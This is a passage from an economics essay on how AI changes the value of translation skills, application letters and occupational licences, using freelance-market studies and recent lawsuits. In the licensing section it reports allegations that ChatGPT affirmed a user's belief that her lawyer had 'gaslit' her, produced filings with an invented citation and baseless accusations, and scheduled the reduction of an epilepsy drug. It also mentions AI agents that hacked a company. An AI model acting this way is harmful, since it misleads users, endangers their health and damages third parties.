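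Translation complicates the account of deskilling in Autor and Thompson's framework. Machines have taken over the hardest part of the job, finding the right words in the other language, which has let in people with less training. The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators refuse post-editing, the work of correcting machine translations, and that less skilled people are taking their place. But checking a translation well requires most of the expertise needed to produce a good one. The need for expertise may have fallen less than buyers' willingness to pay for it. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that treating the machine's version as nearly finished allows agencies to redefine the translator's job as fixing it.

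Inventory clerks grew in number as their pay fell, but American translators have declined in both number and pay. This is probably because many translations no longer involve a person, a case that Autor and Thompson's model doesn't cover. The Financial Times has heard that more companies are dropping human checks of translations.

The clearest figures on this come from China. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) cites an industry report in which technology alone completes nearly 30% of translation assignments, and post-editing, where people correct machine output, accounts for about 40%. The industry's output fell in 2025, though that total excludes technology companies that sell AI translation. Yet about 6.9 million people work in translation in China, 0.9% more than a year earlier.

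虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a Chinese article based on interviews with four translators, reports that rates for written translation have fallen from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to a typical 150–200 or less. The older rate was for high-end work, so the fall for comparable work may be smaller. Since 2024, agencies have cut rates several times and stopped paying for repeated words. Some of the damage comes from the pandemic, which stopped international events, and from foreign firms later cutting back in China, rather than from AI.

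Newcomers, who used to gain experience on simple, low-paid jobs, seem to suffer most. Those jobs now pay too little to live on, and clients with demanding work choose only translators with years of experience. Training is shrinking too. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the world's leading schools for translators, announced in 2025 that it would close its in-person graduate programmes in summer 2027. 樊 reports that many observers blame AI for the decision.

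*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes technology-related jobs in the language industry as quite healthy, with linguists qualifying for a growing range of roles. Translators who know when to use machine translation stand out. These jobs probably exist, but the figures on pay and employment suggest that they haven't made up for the losses. Translators' associations have begun to demand transparency about the use of their members' work as training data.

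### Interpreters

Interpreters work live, often in the same room as their clients, and AI seems to have hurt them less than translators so far. US statistics count the two together, which makes the difference hard to see. The best available figure is an estimate in the 虎嗅网 article that Chinese interpreters have lost at least 20% of their orders, mainly because live AI subtitles are cheap enough for small and medium-sized meetings.

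Prices may even have risen at the top of the market. Anna, one of the four interviewees, runs a translation company and charged 3,500 yuan for a day's interpreting in 2017. She has since specialised in medicine, and her company now charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end work. She thinks AI still can't replace interpreters in confidential meetings or fast, complicated exchanges. In the industry report that 樊 cites, 73% of buyers listed in-person interpreting among their main needs, compared with 60% for written translation.

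Errors in live speech can also do harm before anyone can check them. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) lists cases including a man arrested because software translated an innocent greeting as a threat, and evidence that a court threw out because a machine failed to convey what a police officer was asking. The list comes from an interpreter with an obvious interest, and it doesn't show how often human interpreters make similar mistakes. But it helps explain why police, hospitals and courts have more reason to keep paying human interpreters than the organisers of a sales meeting do.

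Speech translation is likely to follow the same course as written translation, with AI taking over cheap, low-stakes work first. If so, interpreters at routine business meetings will lose out next, while those in federal courts are protected by a statute and by the greater difficulty of their work.

### What fluent English was worth

The OECD found that English was the most requested language in online job advertisements in a group of European countries, ahead of French, German and Spanish. In China, where foreign trade was booming, language degrees were the most prestigious in the humanities from the early 1990s to around 2000. They led to jobs in foreign companies, the civil service and the big accounting firms. Anna, a translator, recalls that when she took the level-two interpreting exam, fewer than fifty people in the country passed each year. Her first job, as a company secretary who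 also translated, paid about 90,000 yuan a year. In her first year as a freelancer, she earned more than 200,000.

For native speakers, English is an advantage only in competition with foreigners, because at home everybody has it. If two equally good copy-editors, one in Manchester and one in Dhaka, bid for the same American client, the Manchester editor has an edge from growing up with a language that the Dhaka editor spent years learning. In Sørensen's terms, part of what a learner earns from English is a return on investment, while the native speaker's edge is closer to pure rent. AI that corrects the Dhaka editor's few unidiomatic phrases removes some of that edge. It also reduces the advantage of Bangladesh's English-speaking elite, whose fluency no longer sets it as far apart from other Bangladeshis.

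Evidence on how far this has gone is mostly indirect and comes from trade. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) reviews research showing that countries with a common language trade more with each other, even after allowing for colonial ties. It estimates that if machine translation halved the remaining language barrier between two markets, their trade would rise by about 16%. It also cites evidence that machine translation does raise trade, especially in products that buyers find hard to search for. Frey argues, reasonably but without measuring the effect, that machine translation will help small firms and professionals in places like Nairobi and Dhaka bid for foreign projects and sell services abroad.

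AI may improve a Kenyan freelancer's English but also do the jobs she bids for. During the 2010s, many enterprising people in poorer countries earned money from online office work, and the Financial Times warns that AI now threatens much of it. The 2020 essay predicts that machine translation will make the world economy more unequal over the following decade, because larger markets bring tougher competition and reward firms that can produce at greater scale.

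### Uneven quality across languages

AI works better in some languages than others because models learn mostly from text on the internet, which is plentiful in English and scarce in many other languages. An executive at the translation company Smartling says in Chain of Thought's *Does AI replace human translators?* (2026) that quality drops in less common languages while the text still reads smoothly, so the mistakes are factual and cultural rather than grammatical. In September 2026, Facebook's English version of a Welsh-language BBC story described two farmers completing an "ethnic harvesting challenge" to remember two "victims". The farmers had actually sheared sheep for 24 hours to raise money for charity, according to a reader's correction in Holderness's *Trust tech translation?* (2026).

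Older translation systems needed large numbers of matched sentences for each pair of languages. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* explains that a language model can usually produce reasonable translations with far fewer, as long as it has seen some text in both languages.

Models' uneven performance across languages affects who uses AI. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free chatbot between April and September 2024. English was heavily overrepresented in conversations from Asia and Africa, particularly where models handled local languages badly. They also cite research that found AI adoption was about 20% lower than expected in countries where poorly served languages predominate, after allowing for income, demographics and internet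 access.

In countries where AI models work better in English than in the local language, people who know English get a better assistant. AI could therefore help an English-speaking graduate in Dakar catch up with rivals in London while pulling further ahead of neighbours who speak only Wolof. The graduate's lead over those neighbours would shrink only as models improve in Wolof, and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

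## Application letters, credentials and reputations

Fluent writing was also worth money to people who never sold their writing, because employers treated a good application as evidence of other abilities. In Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, a Wharton professor who studies markets explains that firms need such evidence because they have to choose among applicants, sometimes 250 or more, whose ability they can't observe directly. Firms don't avoid this choice by lowering the salary until only one person applies. A letter helps them choose only if weaker candidates find it harder to write a good one.

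### Why a costly letter is informative

The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in 1973. Suppose a tailored application letter takes 20 units of time and effort for an able worker and 60 for a weak worker, who has to look up what the able one already knows. If the employer believes that letter-writers are able, that belief is worth 40 units to anyone who writes. The able worker gains 20 by writing, and the weak worker would lose 20. Only able workers write, so the employer's belief is correct.

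The letter works because the two costs differ. If it cost everyone 30, everyone would write. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast interview with the economist Bo Cowgill, Benzell and Fradkin compare the letter to a tribe's rule that new members must kill a lion. The tribe has no use for the lion, but only tough people can kill one. Once the tribe has guns, killing a lion no longer shows that someone is tough.

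Now suppose AI cuts the cost of the letter to 2 for both workers. If employers still trusted letters, anyone could gain 38 by writing one, so everyone writes one. Employers then learn nothing from the letters and treat every applicant as average. If half the applicants are able, each can expect to gain 20, or 18 after the cost of the letter. Able applicants are only 2 worse off than before, because they no longer have to spend 20 on proving themselves, while weak applicants are 18 better off. Able applicants lose more when they are a smaller share of applicants. If only one in ten is able, each applicant's expected gain after the cost of the letter is 2, so able applicants lose nine-tenths of what they gained before.

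A signal can also lose its value while remaining hard to produce. The belief was worth 40 because an able worker's output was worth 40 more than a weak worker's. If AI helps with the job itself and narrows the difference to 10, an able worker won't spend 20 to prove their ability, and the employer has less reason to ask for proof. Evidence from two freelance marketplaces suggests that both are happening.

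### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

Employers on Freelancer.com post one-off jobs, and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses the company's internal records on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the details of the post and understood the goal. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same person scored zero on them. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

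Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26; the average bid was about $149. When Galdin and Silbert looked separately at clear English, professional tone and mentions of relevant skills, they found no detectable effect on hiring.

Employers seem to have wanted careful freelancers. On average, freelancers spent only about a minute and a half reading a post and writing a proposal. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals, which employers could see even though they couldn't see the time spent. Once hired, these freelancers also more often finished the job with a five-star rating.

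In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes proposals. Its proposals averaged 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones people spent the most time on scored lower. By spring 2024, employers valued an extra standard deviation of tailoring only as much as a $15 lower bid, and tailoring no longer predicted a good result. The time a freelancer spent on a proposal still predicted one, but employers could no longer tell how much time that was. Scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer meant much. Employers may still have valued tailoring partly because some were slow to change their habits.

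To estimate how this affects who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to data from before ChatGPT. They then removed proposals from the model, so that employers could choose only on price and visible records. In this simulated market, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Nobody has observed those two changes in real hiring. The simulation assumes proposals become worthless, but in the real data they kept more than half their value. It also infers each worker's ability from their bids and the time they spent, and leaves out everything else AI changed, including how well people do the jobs.

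The simulation is more useful for showing why able workers lose. They tend to ask for more money because taking on a job costs them more, so they do badly when employers choose on price. Average wages fall by 5%, but workers as a group lose only 4% of their gains from the market, partly because they no longer spend time on proposals. Employers end up roughly as well off as before, since lower wages make up for weaker hires. The total loss is about 1%, so most of the effect is a transfer from able workers to less able ones.

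### The retreat to work histories

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the same writing tool with a different design. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, so the researchers could compare people with and without access, before and after the launch. Employers couldn't tell who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million bids on 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post.

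Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, and freelancers who had previously tailored least gained most. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer to an applicant) fell by 52%. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. Employers couldn't tell which proposals were written without the tool, so freelancers who still wrote every word themselves also lost much of the benefit of tailoring.

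The 52% change covers the whole market, so the tool may not be its only cause. GPT-4 had come out five weeks earlier, and Galdin and Silbert found that the value of tailoring had begun to fall soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Employers turned to work histories instead. The correlation between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past reviews, rose by 22%. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, among the applications employers probably looked at, employers valued a reputation score one standard deviation higher as much as a bid $28 lower before ChatGPT, and as much as a bid $46 lower by spring 2024. The two studies use overlapping data from one company, so they support each other's measurements but can't show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

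A work history is hard to fake because each review comes from a client who paid for a job, but newcomers don't have one. The share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%, while the average number of applicants per job rose from 29 to 63. Newcomers were therefore applying in large numbers just as the proposal, their best chance of standing out, lost its value. Work histories also don't fully replace the information employers used to get from proposals. In Galdin and Silbert's model, the visible facts about a freelancer, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

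Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion, bids or wages. This differs from the 5% fall in wages in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but the data end five months after the tool arrived, and Cui and colleagues call the result preliminary. Most freelancers sent the AI's draft almost unchanged. When the same freelancer spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted proposals. Some of that rise may be because people edit more carefully when a job suits them.

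### When work histories lose value too

The shift towards work histories looks less secure over a longer period and a wider range of work. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from the start of 2021 to early 2026, across more occupations than coding and marketing. They asked whether AI was causing commoditisation, in which buyers come to see suppliers as interchangeable and choose on price.

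The researchers divided each freelancer's profile into four parts: self-presentation (title, description and skill tags), credentials (education, past employment and portfolio), reputation (ratings, client comments and badges) and hourly rate. Software turned the text into numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance which degrees or skills mattered.

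For each quarter, a statistical model used the profiles to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win. Siddiq and Zhang ran it with all sixteen combinations of the four profile parts and averaged how much each part changed the prediction. This average, called a Shapley value, splits the credit fairly when the parts overlap, as when a freelancer with a good degree also has good reviews. The researchers then compared how the values changed after ChatGPT's release in jobs with high and low AI exposure. Translation had the highest exposure score, and audio production had a score of zero.

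In the most exposed work, the contribution of self-presentation fell by 2.8%, credentials by 2.4% and reputation by 2.9% relative to unexposed work, a combined fall of 7.8%. The contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the combined fall reached 10.1% and the contribution of price rose by 1.8%.

These percentages are easy to misread. Contracts in the most exposed work fell by 7%, and the four contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts, so most of the 7.8% follows from the arithmetic. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and put more weight on price having moved the other way. Profiles also reveal a person's occupation. If clients need fewer translators, the word "translator" predicts fewer contracts, which lowers the measured value of self-presentation even if clients choose among translators as before.

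Siddiq and Zhang compared freelancers within the same market, splitting them into halves by the strength of their profiles before ChatGPT. The stronger half won more contracts, but its lead shrank by about 6% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10% in the final year. The gap in contracts between expensive and cheap freelancers also narrowed, by 3% over the whole period (too small to distinguish from chance) and by 8% in the final year. If clients had started to treat a high price as a mark of quality, work would have moved to the expensive freelancers instead. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* wrongly describes the 8% as an increase in contracts won by cheaper workers.

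The researchers checked these results by randomly shuffling the AI exposure scores among the 102 job types 2,000 times. For the final year, random scores produced effects as large as the real ones in 17% of shuffles for profile strength and 12% for price, but for both together in only 0.5%. The evidence that buyers now care less about profiles and more about price is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large either change is.

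The profiles date from March 2026, so they don't show exactly what clients saw in earlier years. Freelancers who had closed their accounts by then are missing, and they may include those AI hurt most. Siddiq and Zhang also can't tell whether clients changed their minds or different clients came to the site. The exposure scores are out of date too, with graphic designers at zero and software developers close to it, although AI can now produce logos and working code. Since AI probably affected the supposedly unexposed jobs as well, the real change may be larger than the estimate.

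The Freelancer.com and Upwork results seem to conflict, since reputation came to matter more on one site and less on the other. Differences in timing and type of work could plausibly explain this. In 2023, AI could write a programmer's proposal much better than it could finish the programmer's job. Employers still cared who did the work, so they looked for better evidence of ability than the proposal. Their sensitivity to price barely changed in Galdin and Silbert's data. But AI could already produce much of what translators and copywriters sold. A client who expects an acceptable result from almost anyone has little reason to pay extra for good reviews.

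If this explanation is right, AI first devalues what people write about themselves and makes proven records more valuable, then devalues those records as it becomes able to do the work itself. Established freelancers would benefit for a few years before losing their lead. No study has yet followed the same employers through both stages.

### When AI makes a signal sharper

AI doesn't have to make applications less informative. Suppose it cut the cost of writing a letter from 20 to 2 for the able worker but only from 60 to 45 for the weak one. The weak worker would still lose by writing, so letters would distinguish the two as well as before, and the able worker would save 18.

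*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models this possibility. The quality of an application is the sum of the sender's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise, and the employer wants to know only the expertise. The effect of AI depends on whether experts get a bigger boost than novices, as measured by the covariance between boost and expertise. Suppose an expert's letter scores 7 without AI and a novice's scores 5. If AI adds 1 to the expert's score and 3 to the novice's, both score 8 and the employer can't tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap doubles to 4. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it acts as extra noise and makes expertise harder to judge.

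The paper illustrates the favourable case with an informal experiment by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos. Abram and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated them blind. Both scored higher with the generator, but the artist gained more, because years of training had taught the artist how to describe techniques and styles.

To test applications, the researchers then recruited 343 people in 2023 with experience in data science, consulting, or running a retail or education business. Each wrote pitches in their own field and in one they didn't know, first alone and then with ChatGPT. About 800 evaluators with relevant hiring or investing experience, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

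ChatGPT made the pitches look better and more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4–9%. The evaluators found it harder to tell which writers were experts, but on average they gave the writers the same 45% chance of being experts with or without ChatGPT. The size of the increase in errors depends on the measure. The 9% is a rise in the logarithm of the squared error, while the plain squared error rose by only about 1%, which could be due to chance.

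The result reversed for writers from countries where English isn't a main language. On the logarithmic measure, errors fell by about a sixth for them and rose by nearly a fifth for writers from English-speaking countries. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has worked in education, for instance, can steer ChatGPT with the field's English terms, while a novice with weak English doesn't know them. A second measure, based on how unsure evaluators were, showed no clear improvement. Still, better prose may help the editor in Dhaka from the discussion of fluent English by letting employers see expertise that clumsy sentences used to hide.

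An experiment from before ChatGPT supports the idea that help with writing can simply make an applicant easier to understand. Researchers gave job-seekers on an online platform software that suggested corrections to their résumés. Cui and colleagues report that it increased hiring without making employers less satisfied. But the software only corrected what people had written and couldn't invent a knowledgeable-sounding answer for them.

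In the podcast, Cowgill adds that the design of the test matters. If many candidates are already close to the top mark, AI can only lift the others towards them. A more open task, such as a take-home data analysis, leaves experts room to pull ahead. How long they can do so depends on how capable AI becomes. Cowgill also said that a trained economist would get further with a hard theorem than a schoolchild using the same AI, but allowed that AI might become good enough to solve it for either of them. AI can now do this for a great deal of mathematics.

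### Letters for graduate jobs

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran a field experiment that was closer to ordinary hiring than short proposals for small freelance jobs. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Half could use ChatGPT 3.5 and got a ten-minute guide to it, while the others had no access to chatbots. Two recruiters from each firm marked the letters without knowing about the experiment.

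ChatGPT improved students' application letters by about 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained most, but interview invitations didn't increase. Recruiters cared mostly about motivation and clarity, and ChatGPT improved neither. It polished introductions and conclusions but couldn't make students' reasons for wanting the job more convincing, even though they repeatedly asked it to. It cut grammatical errors by 39% but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

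This differs from Freelancer.com because tailoring a proposal means responding to the job post, which the AI can read, while explaining a student's motivation takes details the AI doesn't have unless the student provides them. The finding may not last, because current models write far better than ChatGPT 3.5 and can interview a student about their reasons before drafting. With only 137 students, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect on invitations.

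The researchers then asked 401 other recruiters to judge some of the letters. The recruiters did no better than chance at spotting which ones had involved ChatGPT. When told which had, they rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more likely to want to interview the writers. So writing well alone is still rewarded, but only where somebody can prove it. Abbas Nejad and colleagues used their results in a model of the job market and estimate that AI-written letters reduce its efficiency by up to 0.8%, close to the 1% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation.

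### Admission essays and degrees

A university application essay works much like a job letter. Galdin and Silbert cite research showing that essays were an important signal of student quality. Applicants write them at home, and nobody checks whether the work is their own. If AI affects essays as it affected proposals, admissions officers will learn less from them and rely more on grades, test scores and interviews. That is an inference, because the studies of job applications didn't look at admissions.

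The essay was an imperfect signal long before ChatGPT, because families could pay for coaching. Benzell recalls getting help with a résumé in high school. Cowgill sees AI as the latest case of signal dilution, in which a signal that was once hard to produce becomes easy for at least some people. Tutoring for the SAT, the American admissions test, is an earlier case. Paid coaching favoured the rich, but AI extends similar help to almost everyone, so it may both reduce the advantage of wealthy applicants and make the essay less informative.

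Degrees are harder to dilute because they combine several signals. A graduate has won a place, spent years and often a lot of money, and passed the course. AI mainly threatens the last signal. Cowgill says that teachers could once tell quickly from an assignment who knew the material, and that ChatGPT now interferes with this. Where universities mark unsupervised work, a good grade is now weaker evidence that a student knows the subject. But places at selective universities are as scarce as before, and Cowgill suspects that much of the value of a degree, particularly an MBA, already comes from having been admitted.

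AI can also reduce the value of a degree that its holder earned honestly. Everyone in Siddiq and Zhang's sample was already working on Upwork in 2022, and most had finished studying before ChatGPT existed, so AI-written coursework can't explain why their credentials now predict fewer contracts. If the decline is real, the likelier cause is that the work of graduates and non-graduates has become more similar. That would fit the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, in which AI shrank the gap between better- and less-educated adults to a quarter of its size. But Siddiq and Zhang's credentials category also includes past jobs and portfolios, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of degrees.

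Degrees might even become more valuable for a while as application letters stop distinguishing candidates. An employer with 200 equally polished applications needs some other way to narrow them down, and the name of a university is easy to check. The shift towards reputation scores on Freelancer.com shows how quickly employers can switch to another signal.

### Tests, interviews and trial work

When AI makes applications easy to write, the obvious response is to watch people work. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin expects employers to use more live conversations and perhaps live tests, especially for better-paid jobs. Galdin also suggests short trial contracts, in which an employer pays someone to do the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. In Cowgill and colleagues' study, evaluators offered about $37 per pitch for a background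 check or market research, and about $2 more when the writer had used ChatGPT. When the researchers asked in a later survey what people would use instead of text, respondents who hired people chose interviews most often.

Supervision makes the test harder for weak candidates than for strong ones again, as in Spence's example, because weak candidates can't hand it to a machine. It also moves much of the work from applicants to employers. After ChatGPT's release, employers on Freelancer.com seriously considered about 17 applicants for the average coding job. Spending fifteen minutes with each would take more than four hours, for a job that paid about $108. Interviews make sense for a permanent post, but not for most freelance work, where employers will probably keep relying on reviews and price.

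Newcomers have the most to gain from supervised tests, because a test takes an hour, while building a reputation takes months and requires someone to hire you first. Tests favor people who can afford coaching, as the SAT does, but having no tests may be worse. Cowgill and colleagues warn that employers who lose one source of information may fall back on race or other group characteristics. Something similar happened after American "ban the box" reforms stopped employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring.

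Supervised tests are worth their cost only while the differences they detect matter to the employer. A translation agency can test ten translators in a room without computers and find out which is best. But if its clients are happy with a machine's draft and a quick check, the agency has no reason to pay the best translator more.

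## Licences: why they hold longer and how AI gets round them

The law lets a translation agency replace its best translator with software, but it doesn't let a hospital do the same with its surgeons. An occupational licence is legal permission that a person needs to do a given kind of work, so it protects its holders even when buyers would accept someone cheaper or a machine. Only a legislature, a regulator or a court can remove that protection, and they usually move more slowly than the technology.

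### How common licences are and what they are worth

Licences limit supply because newcomers must first meet conditions such as training, an examination or a clean criminal record. In the United States and the European Union, about a quarter of workers have jobs that legally require a licence, according to Blair and Chung's *Licensure as a Credential* (2024). *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) uses national surveys to give comparable figures for 44 countries. The share of workers with a licence ranges from about 14% in Denmark to more than 40% in India and South Africa. Licences are more common in countries that are poorer, worse governed or have more informal work, though these correlations don't show which causes which.

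Licensed workers in these surveys earn 6–19% more than comparable unlicensed ones, depending on how Hartley and Kleiner make the comparison. Some of that premium repays training, so not all of it is scarcity rent. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2019) compared occupations that only some states license, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Licensing an occupation raised wages by about 15% and cut the number of people in it by 29%.

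For newcomers, the higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the training the law required, so joining a licensed occupation left them worse off financially. People already in the job when the rule arrives clearly benefit if lawmakers exempt them from its requirements. Existing licence holders should also benefit if AI unexpectedly raises their pay, because they have already paid to enter the occupation.

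Blair and Chung tested whether a licence also protects its holder from losing work in a recession, using monthly US survey data from before and after the Great Recession and the COVID-19 recession. Around COVID-19, average unemployment rose from 4.3% to 6.5% among unlicensed workers and from 1.5% to 2.7% among licensed ones. After adjusting for education, ability and industry, the rise was 0.8 percentage points smaller for licensed workers in that recession and 1.1 points smaller in the Great Recession, a difference of roughly a third of the rise among unlicensed workers. The difference came from fewer layoffs, and it didn't appear when they repeated the test with a false start date a year before the real recession.

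This is only indirect evidence about AI, because in a recession buyers want less of everything for a while, whereas AI offers them a permanent substitute for one kind of work. But it shows that employers who need to cut costs tend to keep the staff they are legally required to have.

### The case for licensing

A patient can't easily tell a well-trained surgeon from a badly trained one before the operation, and sometimes not afterwards either. When buyers can't judge training, well-trained people can't charge more for it, so too few people train and everyone gets worse service. A compulsory minimum level of training fixes this. It can also protect bystanders, such as people walking past a building site, and buyers who underestimate how much training matters.

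Kleiner and Soltas found some support for this. Licensing raised prices, but it also raised what buyers were willing to pay, which offset about 80% of the price increase. Even so, licensing destroyed about 12% of the value of the trade in these occupations. Workers bore 70% of the loss, mainly because of the time they spent qualifying. The estimate covers only occupations that some states license and others don't. As Kleiner and Soltas point out, it therefore doesn't show the effects of licensing doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Those are the professions where a bad practitioner can do the most harm.

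AI weakens the quality argument for licensing where it does the expert task reliably, because compulsory training no longer improves the work. The argument gets stronger where AI still makes mistakes that buyers can't see, as it does in translation.

### The worked example with a licence

In the earlier worked example, a machine took over the expert half of an hour-long job, and the pay of the 100 experts fell from $50 an hour to $20 because anyone could do the rest. Now suppose the law still allows only the 100 licence holders to do the remaining half.

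With the machine, each licence holder makes two units an hour. Together they make 200, which sell for $37.50 each, so each holder earns $75 an hour, 50% more than before.

| | Before AI | Expert task automated, no licence | Expert task automated, licence | Licence, and the remaining task takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 210 | 100 | 100 |
| Units per hour | 100 | 420 | 200 | 400 |
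| Price per unit | $50 | $10 | $37.50 | $12.50 |
| Hourly wage | $50 | $20 | $75 | $50 |

Compared with the open market, the licence costs buyers $8,525 an hour. Licence holders gain $5,500 of that, or $55 each. Nobody receives the other $3,025, which is what buyers would have gained from another 220 units at $10 that no one is allowed to make. Buyers may not notice these losses, because the price has dropped from $50 to $37.50, leaving them $1,875 an hour better off than before AI, and they have never seen the $10 price.

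The holders' windfall depends on their number staying at 100. The job is now easy and pays $75, so other people will want to qualify. If another 100 qualified, the 200 holders would make 400 units and earn $25 each, hardly more than general workers. A licence is therefore worth most where entry is slow or someone caps the number of places, as the US federal courts do for their interpreters' examination.

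A licence also limits how many people may do the work but not how much each of them can do. If AI halves the time that the remaining task takes, the 100 holders make 400 units an hour and their pay drops back to $50. Their pay peaks at about $78, when each makes two and a half units an hour, and further productivity gains lower it. At about 4.7 units an hour, the licence is worth nothing, even if no unlicensed person has entered the market.

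### Advice straight to the consumer

Licensing laws mostly restrict people who provide a service to others. They leave people free to represent themselves in court, and chatbots make that much easier. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two recent studies flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without a lawyer, and that the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Lawyers still have a monopoly on representing clients, but some people who would have hired one no longer need to, and others could never have afforded one.

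The American arm of Nippon Life, a Japanese insurer, has brought a lawsuit that raises the question of whether a company supplying such help is itself practising law without a licence. The insurer says that Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. Dela Torre allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it answered that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to continue alone, with two lawsuits, more than 60 filings and a subpoena. The filings included an invented citation and unsupported accusations against one of the insurer's own lawyers.

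Nippon Life sued OpenAI in the federal court for northern Illinois. It accuses the company of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and breaking the Illinois Attorney Act, a law from the mid-1800s that bars unlicensed people from practising law. A 1917 Illinois law that forbids corporations to provide legal services looks like a better fit for a company with a chatbot, but Kalish notes that Nippon Life didn't invoke it.

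OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and that software which predicts the next words can't have the knowledge or intent the claims require. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the product and allegedly knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. The insurer also cites OpenAI's own account of how a swarm of its AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon Life says is hard to reconcile with the claim that the software merely predicts words.

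Kalish thinks OpenAI wants it both ways, praising ChatGPT's legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, since a tool can produce a good brief without intending anything. But OpenAI's argument about knowledge and intent is aimed at the claims of interference and abetting. It is a weaker answer to the licensing claim. The Illinois Supreme Court said in 1841 that the Attorney Act was meant to protect clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", which can harm a client whatever the pretender intends.

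As of 9 October 2026, the court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss. A ruling for Nippon Life could push AI companies to make their chatbots refuse legal questions, which would restore some of the lawyers' protection and leave people without lawyers worse off. A ruling for OpenAI would keep this route open in Illinois, at least until somebody sues under the 1917 law. It makes sense that an insurer sued, because an opponent who has to answer 60 filings knows about them, while lawyers who lose a client to ChatGPT may never find out.

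The same question has come up in medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive.

### Passing the work to other staff

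Employers can also stay within licensing law by giving a task to a less qualified worker who uses AI. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a Utah project is testing whether dental hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI policy office, gives pink eye and urinary tract infections as examples of diagnoses routine enough for AI.

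In the worked example, this would be like opening the job to 100 hygienists as well as the 100 original holders. Patients pay less, hygienists earn more and dentists lose part of their rent. Unlicensed workers still can't compete, because hygienists need licences too. Dentists would probably resist this less if it freed them for more complicated and better-paid work, as happened with the accounting clerks.

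Other professionals' licences can hold AI back. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) points out that most pharmacy laws assume that a doctor personally approves each prescription renewal. A pharmacist who filled a renewal approved by an AI could therefore be exceeding their legal authority and risking their own licence. Even a perfectly reliable AI doctor would struggle to get its prescriptions filled unless somebody changed or suspended the rules.

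### Utah suspends its own rules

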